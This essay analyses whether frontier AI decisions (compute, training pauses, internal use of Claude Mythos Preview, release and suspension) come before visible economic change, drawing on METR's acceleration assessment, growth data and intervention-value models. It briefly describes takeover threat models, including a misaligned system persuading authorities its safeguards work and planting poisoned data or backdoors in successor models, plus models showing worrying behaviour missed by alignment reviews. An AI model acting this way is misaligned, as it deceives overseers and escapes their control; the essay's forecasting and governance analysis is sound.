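# Influencing AI development when the key decisions come before visible economic change

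## What is decided before AI changes the economy

A few frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They decide how much computing power to put into a new model, when to start training it, what their own staff may do with it, and who else gets to use it. They make most of these decisions weeks or months before the public can try the model. Effects on growth, wages and employment come later, because other firms first have to adopt the model and reorganize their work around it. Some researchers therefore argue that the decisions that determine how advanced AI turns out will be made before the technology has much visible effect on the economy. If they are right, a government that waited for economic statistics to change would act too late.

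Whether that is right depends largely on which decisions one means. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Those stages are too broad to show every decision that matters, but the history of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows the others. Anthropic began using it internally in February 2026 and withheld it from general sale, but published two long documents about it.

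### From the computing budget to public release

Executives decide how to divide a developer's computing power between training new models, running experiments, serving customers and safety work. Outsiders mostly learn of the division when a company decides to mention it. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the extra computing needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the tighter safeguards to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. A company can't recover computing time it has already used, but it can easily divide next month's differently, and it can quietly expand or cut monitoring.

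Company leaders next decide when to train a model. They can postpone a run or stop one partway, though they lose time by doing so. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of data, and post-training then shapes its behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The main reasons were the security of the model's files and its alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The public heard about the delay only after the company had decided on it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models when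 both were already under way, according to *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Once a usable version of a model exists, its developer can deploy it internally, which means using it only within the company, including for the company's own research. Early signs during the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving a model to staff at large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that staff got access on 24 February. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the card's alignment chapter, adds that a team drawn from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel and found no coherent misaligned goals. The review also missed the most worrying behaviour, which came to light only during later, monitored use.

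Anthropic published the card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found a longer gap for GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI for six months before release, though the paper stresses how little public evidence there is on internal use. A developer can end internal use quickly, but this does not undo work the model has already done. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

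Internal use of AI models matters most when the work is AI research. Automating AI research means using AI systems to design, train and test further AI systems. If each new model helps build a better one, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview in this area early on. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists research and development, model training and security among the model's internal uses, some of them without frequent human involvement. Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, and that a company that could go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might earn more by keeping a model internal than by selling it.

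Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. One threshold in its policy is AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview falls short of this threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Outsiders can read the reasoning, except for some passages redacted from the risk document, but they cannot easily check it because part of the evidence is the judgement of Anthropic's own staff. Using a model to help build its successor is also hard to undo, because any training code or data it contributed remains after the model is switched off. Anthropic lists poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in code among the ways a misaligned model could do lasting damage.

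Throughout this period, the developer has to guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Company leaders and security staff choose how much protection to pay for, and they have good reason to publish few details. They can tighten security at any time, but doing so won't recover weights that have already been stolen.

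In April Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company offered it only to organisations that maintain important software and limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic notes that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model from everyone else. The company chose to do so, and could have loosened the restriction or withdrawn the partners' access.

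Public release followed on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that this came less than three months after Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. The public version, Claude Fable 5, was a newer model of the same class. Anthropic had set it to pass requests on sensitive subjects to an older, weaker model, which happened in under 5% of sessions. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access altogether. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*, a software site's archive page, attributes this to a US government export-control directive, so in this case a government made the decision rather than the company. Anthropic later restored access.

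Boards can also intervene at this stage. A safety committee of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit can halt a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the company's restructuring.

Outsiders see more as a model moves towards release, but the decisions do not get steadily harder to reverse. The June launch was the most public step, yet Anthropic withdrew the model within three days because it ran the model on machines it controlled. A developer that publishes weights for download cannot do this. By contrast, a company can use a model to build its successor while outsiders see almost nothing, and nobody can fully undo that.

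### Why world output is a poor clock

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave reasons to think the early decisions are important. He objected to forecasters' habit of using world output, the total value of what the world produces in a year, to date AI's arrival. Some defined transformative AI as software that would speed up economic growth tenfold. Others took the absence of unusual growth as a sign that such AI must be far off.

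Kokotajlo thought the event to watch for was the point of no return, after which people hoping to change the outcome have lost most of their ability to do so. It can pass well before anything dramatic happens. In one example from *The date of AI Takeover*, a superhuman system is still confined to its developer's machines, but nobody knows how to align it, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. People might also lose their influence gradually, over several years.

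Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, though quite possibly different ones, and that each would follow after its own lag. Unless the capabilities are closely related and the lags similar, there is no reason for the two events to coincide, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to.

He then lists ways the point of no return could come first. To automate much of the economy, AI has to be cheaper than human workers, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day might be enough to steer a political faction. Seizing political or military power may also be faster than building factories and developing new products, which takes years. A misaligned system might not need to seize power if it could persuade the authorities that its safeguards worked and that the critics were paranoid. People could do similar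 damage with weaker AI tools, and persuasion technology could wreck public debate before anybody had solved the safety problem. Rival powers might hoard their best systems, so that those systems never affected the economy. Or AI could speed up research so much that, by the time one generation of tools had raised world growth above 3% a year, developers had already built several better generations, at least one of them dangerous.

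Kokotajlo calls this a brainstorm and attaches no probabilities to it. It shows that the point of no return could come before growth speeds up, but not that this is likely. He concedes that it could also come just as growth speeds up, or years afterwards. Hoarding and runaway research would depend on the decisions by frontier developers described above, but products already on sale could cause the collapse of public debate. He firmly concludes only that economic output is loosely connected to the point of no return, which is what he thinks is worth forecasting.

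One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so we should expect some extra growth first. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks (he uses 30% as an illustration), and that by then AI could plausibly do enough to open at least one of the routes. He also offered a historical precedent, arguing that European powers had locked in their dominance by 1700, before world growth took off. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of his essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, replied that Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, already fast by the standards of earlier history, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought.

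He was partly criticizing an older definition by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. "Takeoff" is AI's transition from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to AI Impacts, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This is slow only compared with doubling in a year, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a cruder version of a powerful system is easier to build and would have nearly as large an effect, so weaker systems should affect the economy first.

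A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can fully replace human workers, so total output is the sum of human and AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, and the total from about 1.01 to 2. Slight growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff only just meets the definition of slow.

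If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, world output first doubles in a single year when AI output goes from 0.125 to 1.25. Over the previous four years, world output has risen by only an eighth. AI progress is as steady as before, but anyone watching world output would see one unusual year of about 11% growth and then a doubling.

The disagreement is still open. After discussing the essay with Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected economic growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products take far less time to develop and deploy than earlier technologies did.

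### Early, hidden and final

People who say that the important decisions about AI come early may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Whether the decisions come before the economic effects depends on how long adoption takes. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines a "diffusion gap" between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. These are one writer's guesses, but even three years is enough time for several generations of models at the pace of 2026.

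Another claim is that the decisions come before the public is aware of them. This can be false even if the decisions come before visible economic change. In one of Kokotajlo's own scenarios, slow adoption keeps growth flat for years, but everybody is already alarmed because weaker AI systems are making a great deal of money and the research trends are obvious. People could read about Mythos Preview six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it, much sooner than its effects could have appeared in growth figures.

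The claim that the decisions are irreversible is wrong for most of the steps in the Mythos history, since developers have postponed training, paused internal access and suspended a public release. It is true of stolen or published weights, and probably of a successor that an untrustworthy model helped to build. Whether a decision can be reversed does not depend on whether it is secret, since publishing weights is public but final, while a secret change to the computing budget is easy to reverse.

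If the key decisions come before visible economic change, rules that wait for that change will take effect too late to influence them, whatever the public knows. Disclosure helps when a decision is hidden and somebody could still act on the information. When a step is final, a check has to come before it. The later sections therefore evaluate each intervention by the decision it can change, its lead time (the time from starting work on it to the day it first constrains or informs a decision), the size of its effect, and whether it would still be worth having if the economic effects came first.

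## Does the evidence show that the decisions come first?

By late 2026 AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, while productivity in the wider economy had barely moved. This is roughly what one would expect to see partway through if the key decisions come before visible economic change. But Anthropic withheld much of the evidence about its research, and faster research could still run into limits before it settles anything.

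### A doubling at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of AI research automation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), but the companies give it free use of their models.

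METR's main measurement relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

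The result depends a good deal on how the scores are analysed. Other analysis choices gave METR results from 1.1 to 2.9, and at 1.1 there would be almost nothing to explain. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests that this number may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

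Much also depends on models that the public has never used. METR did not try these models itself but worked from Anthropic's records. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the day most employees got access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with an otherwise unchanged pace, a reading that the public models alone would allow. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. That would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

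The jump may be due to extra computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have used more than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, in which case later models could return to a slower pace. METR considered this explanation for the acceleration as a whole and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

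In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's progress may have sped up in late 2025 only because the company got the benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This suggestion is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no speedup in 2024 but showed one of about the same size in late 2025, and neither company has had a second.

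METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. During 2027, it should become possible to tell whether the acceleration came from a new training method or from AI assistance, because a new method raises the pace once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development should keep raising it.

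Readers can't settle the question from the published report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to avoid revealing confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge nostalgebraist's explanation. Even the full report might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw more of the evidence than anyone else outside the company.

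Anthropic's own numbers support the same conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the trend is probably more reliable than the level. In its public risk report that month, the company said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. After reading that version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold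 for accelerated research.

### Heavy investment, little productivity

Economists have found little sign of a comparable change in the economy. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators that should rise if AI were about to cause explosive growth. For each one, the researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, simulate the values they would expect if that trend had gone flat in 2010, and check where the latest one-year average falls among these simulated values. They count a result at or above the 95th percentile as strong evidence of takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence.

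Seven of the twelve indicators are neutral, including growth in total output, output per hour of work, and total factor productivity (the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain). Real interest rates are also neutral, although they should rise if investors expect much higher incomes soon. Electricity generation gives mild evidence, as do two measures of businesses' holdings of computers and software.

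The two indicators that give strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were already rising long before modern AI. Because the method compares them with a flat line, a continuation of that rise will eventually count as strong evidence. Five of the twelve indicators are in the top fifth of their ranges, and chance alone would put two or three there, so the results are slightly unusual. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

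People can already see the money going into AI. Rainey reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) that US output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in a year, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) estimates that data centres could require investment equal to 3.6% of GDP every year through 2032.

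The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that construction and equipment have raised US output by only about 0.3%, because American firms import most of what goes into a data centre. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the gain to about 0.6% and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman warns on *What If?*, the page describing the simulations, that the model tends to show small responses, partly because it is based on data from calmer times.

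These are all effects of spending on AI, and they would look much the same if the models were useless. Furman's simulation leaves out any gains from using AI at work, and he calls the signs of those gains "debatable and not large". Four Federal Reserve Board economists reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), using data mostly up to June. They find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all and that its effects on employment are small and mixed. They attribute the recent rise in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. But companies that make AI models have grown so fast that they now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

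More recent figures are much the same. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau surveys. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with more than 150 million jobs.

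AI has already caused visible change in investment, share prices and the revenue of AI companies, but little in productivity or unemployment. The comparison with Anthropic's research supports the claim that research changes first, but it can't show how long the economy will take to follow. If AI began to speed up Anthropic's work substantially only in 2026, one would expect a few months of flat productivity figures whether adoption takes two years or twenty.

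### From a doubling to full automation

METR's report had a large effect on forecasts. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, thought the world was moving 70% to 90% as fast as in its scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later the group estimated that the speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

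In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier pace. Starting from METR's 1.9 and crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about the same number. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

Its forecasters now all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They reached this view after trying several methods:

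| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
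| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a 1.7 speedup | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of them start from what Anthropic or METR reported about a single company, so an error in those reports would move several of the dates at once. The February date comes from the same model that had assigned the present situation a very low probability, and the forecasters could not establish why it had been wrong.

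Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, so algorithmic efficiency must improve more than twice as fast as before, or three times as fast if compute and algorithms had previously contributed equally. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

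Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. Without extra computing power, doubling or tripling the rate then takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra's estimate is about ten times as much labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put the figure as high as twelve, though EconoTimes notes that METR gave those answers little weight because the staff had not thought about them for long.

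Squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to its starting value. If AI had raised the overall pace by only 20%, the same steps would require about twice as much labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain. If the acceleration does compound, though, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything) within a year.

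Christiano had expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a November podcast in which Christiano said that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If a takeover happened that soon, the economy would have very little time to change first. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are treating a possibility as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

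### Slow adoption, broad automation and scarce computing power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect something very different. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around them. They also expect organisations to wait until AI is reliable before using it where mistakes could do serious harm, as in medicine, however well it does on tests. The adoption figures from 2026 fit this account.

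Slow adoption supports the claim that research decisions come before economic change, because it delays the economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that the early decisions settle very much. They think AI acquires power over the world mainly when people deploy it and give it control of things. If so, firms, professions and regulators will make many of the important choices over a period of years, as they decide where to use it. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo reply, in effect, that a capable enough system could gain power without waiting for ordinary customers. We can't tell who is right about that from evidence about Anthropic's speed.

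Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expected the economy to change before AI took over research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, they argued that a researcher's job requires so many different abilities that an AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. Businesses would automate many of those jobs before AI could do all of a researcher's job, and people would see the effects well before AI caused a runaway acceleration in research. They also thought research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume, so most of AI's value would come from doing ordinary work.

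Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that the larger profits lie elsewhere, AI developers could easily automate their own research first, because they know the work well, have the best models before anyone else and don't need to persuade a customer to use them. METR's findings suggest that this has begun. But Erdil and Barnett were discussing the complete automation of research, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model.

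Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, which would be within about a year of the Superhuman AI Researcher. If the two abilities arrive that close together, whether the key decisions or visible economic change comes first depends mostly on how quickly employers adopt AI. If employers need three years to reorganize, the economic change will come too late to give much warning.

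A shortage of computing power could also slow everything down. On Cotra's assumptions, a hundred times as much research labour would speed up discovery only tenfold if researchers had no more computing power for experiments. If labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than Cotra assumes, the gains would run out sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the details. The AI Futures Project had already lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs in its August model, to account for developers having to train a new model before they can benefit from many software improvements.

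Such limits are difficult to find from outside, as an argument about code shows. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded that if each line of code was as useful as before, AI coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He notes that some colleagues disagree (Kwa, 2026).

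Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code still requires the same amount of other work. Even instant coding would then let them produce only twice as much code. One commenter on Kwa's post made roughly this calculation. Since Anthropic produced eight times as much, either the other work is not such a strict limit or people are writing a lot of code they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. Another commenter described the second situation at work, where easier coding let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

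The evidence up to November 2026 therefore makes it likely that developers will take large steps towards automating their research before AI has much effect on national productivity. According to METR, they have already taken some. Whether they will fully automate their research before then is much less certain, and depends on limits that Anthropic has described only in private. Even if they do, that would not prove that the decisions made along the way are final.

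### How much the public noticed

Events in 2026 counted against the other claim, that these decisions pass unnoticed. Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging AI companies to slow down. METR's findings appeared one week after its team finished work at Anthropic, and the Associated Press reported them the same day. Cotra points out that Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Mowshowitz was surprised that anybody found METR's report surprising, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same thing for months.

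Politicians noticed too, well before AI had any large effect on employment, but they and their voters often cared about other things. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, on electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and on children's use of chatbots. A campaign about electricity bills may still help pass a law about AI research, but legislators won't learn from it when a company has handed more of that research to a model.

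They depend mostly on the companies for that. Chan and Huamani note that AI developers have supplied most of what the public knows about the technology and its risks, while the Trump administration has encouraged them to police themselves. Anthropic now publishes a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power. METR had planned to check how the company divides that power between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion.

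## How to compare acting early with acting late

The evidence from 2026 doesn't show when AI developers will fully automate their research, or whether the decisions they make before then will be final. Someone choosing between a company rule that could start next month and a law that would take three years has to compare them without knowing these things. One way is to estimate what the rule and the law would each achieve if the key decisions came early and if they came late, then weight the estimates by how likely each timing is.

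### Probability times leverage

Let p(t) be the probability that the decision at stake closes at date t, so that nobody can change it afterwards. Let L(t) be an intervention's leverage, the expected difference that a unit of effort makes if the decision closes then. The value V of the intervention is the sum over all possible dates:

V = Σ p(t) × L(t)

The closing date is a point of no return for a single decision. Trevor Levin, on the blog Multiplier, also prefers to forecast decisions rather than AI's abilities. He adds that the important decisions will be spread over many years and that some have probably happened already.

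Leverage is itself a product of three things:

L(t) = T(t) × A(t) × E(t)

T is the chance that the intervention can be in force while the decision is still open. A is the chance that somebody adopts it and developers obey it, and E is the size of its effect if they do. The expected effect is the product of the three, so a law that comes into force after the decision has closed has no expected effect on it, however strict the law is. If a rule can take effect in time but has a 50% chance of being adopted and then a 50% chance of being obeyed, its expected effect is a quarter of E.

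Suppose there is a 30% chance that the decision will be settled within three years, a 40% chance that it will take three to ten years, and a 30% chance that it will take longer. Suppose also that, compared with the middle case, a unit of effort achieves three times as much in the early case and a third as much in the late one. These numbers are all illustrative. The probabilities are invented, and Levin got the multipliers by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Levin warns that the multipliers may be totally wrong.

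| | Early | Middle | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | |
| Value (probability × leverage) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Share of value | 64% | 29% | 7% | 100% |
| Share of value if leverage is equal | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Value with a three-year lead time | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The early case is less likely than the middle one but accounts for nearly two thirds of the value. With equal multipliers, the shares go back to 30%, 40% and 30%, so the whole shift comes from the multipliers, which are based on very little evidence.

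If the intervention has a lead time of three years, T falls to zero in the early case and the value falls from 1.4 to 0.5. A slow intervention would then have to be 2.8 times as strong as a quick one to be worth the same, compared with only about 1.4 times if leverage were equal across the three cases. The dispute about leverage therefore matters most to people choosing between a quick, weak intervention and a slow, strong one.

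Making the slow option faster can also be worthwhile. If its supporters could give it a one-in-three chance of being ready for the early case, its value would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Doubling its effect in the late case would add only 0.1.

Levin applies the same method to a career choice. In the example, a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027 would make someone 40% more effective until 2036. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that about 15% of the importance of AI decisions falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036. Someone who skips the degree can contribute during all three periods, which total 60%. Someone who takes it misses the first 15% but is 1.4 times as effective for the other 45%, which comes to 63%, so taking the degree is slightly better. After Levin applies the multipliers, the three periods count for 44%, 24% and 19%, which makes skipping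 the degree worth 87% and taking it about 60%.

These calculations assume the dates are fixed, but pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities) would change them. If it moved ten percentage points of probability from the early case to the middle one, the slow intervention would be worth 0.6 instead of 0.5. However, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats to humanity, so postponing it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as misused synthetic biology. By that reasoning, delay lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is large compared with the others.

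### Are early scenarios worth more?

The main argument for a high early multiplier is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave this argument a mathematical form. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumed that nobody knows how hard AI safety is, so each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. If a problem will eventually receive ten times as much work, an extra hour spent on it is worth a tenth as much. The value of extra work on AI that comes soon, compared with AI that comes later, is then:

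v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is all the work the problem will have received by the time somebody needs the answer. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues to guess how the early and late scenarios compare on each factor. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3, so work on the early scenario came out roughly three times as valuable even though they thought it much less likely.

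A second model rests on the opposite assumption, that work on a problem attracts more work. A 1% increase today is then still a 1% increase when the deadline arrives, and the comparison depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which puts the later scenario ahead by about half. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The guesses came from five to eight people and varied enough to reverse the answer, so the firmest conclusion was that neither scenario beats the other by several orders of magnitude. In 2015 "soon" also meant within twenty years, which covers most of the dates people now argue about. The method is still useful, but it needs new numbers.

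Greenblatt gives further reasons in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. If AI arrives soon, less will have changed by then, so people can aim their work at companies, techniques and politicians they already know. Early arrival is also more dangerous, and Greenblatt thinks most interventions do more good in dangerous scenarios. People may also think better about a concrete problem than a remote one.

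The early scenario can become more or less neglected from month to month. By November 2026, some of the attention Greenblatt expected only in later scenarios had already arrived. But much of it went to other subjects, so decisions about research inside frontier developers may still be nearly as neglected as before.

The most detailed reply is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a note from Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its main point is that preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows, so one should multiply the reduction in risk by the expected value of the future if humanity avoids a takeover. That value may depend on when AI arrives.

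Two of the group's researchers, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, each estimated this value by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, having enough people with good values in charge, and having those people reason and bargain well. Taylor got 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. Taylor's estimates are roughly three to five times MacAskill's, but both researchers put 2035 highest. A very early arrival makes it easier for a small group to seize power, and a late one gives authoritarian governments, particularly China's, more influence over the result.

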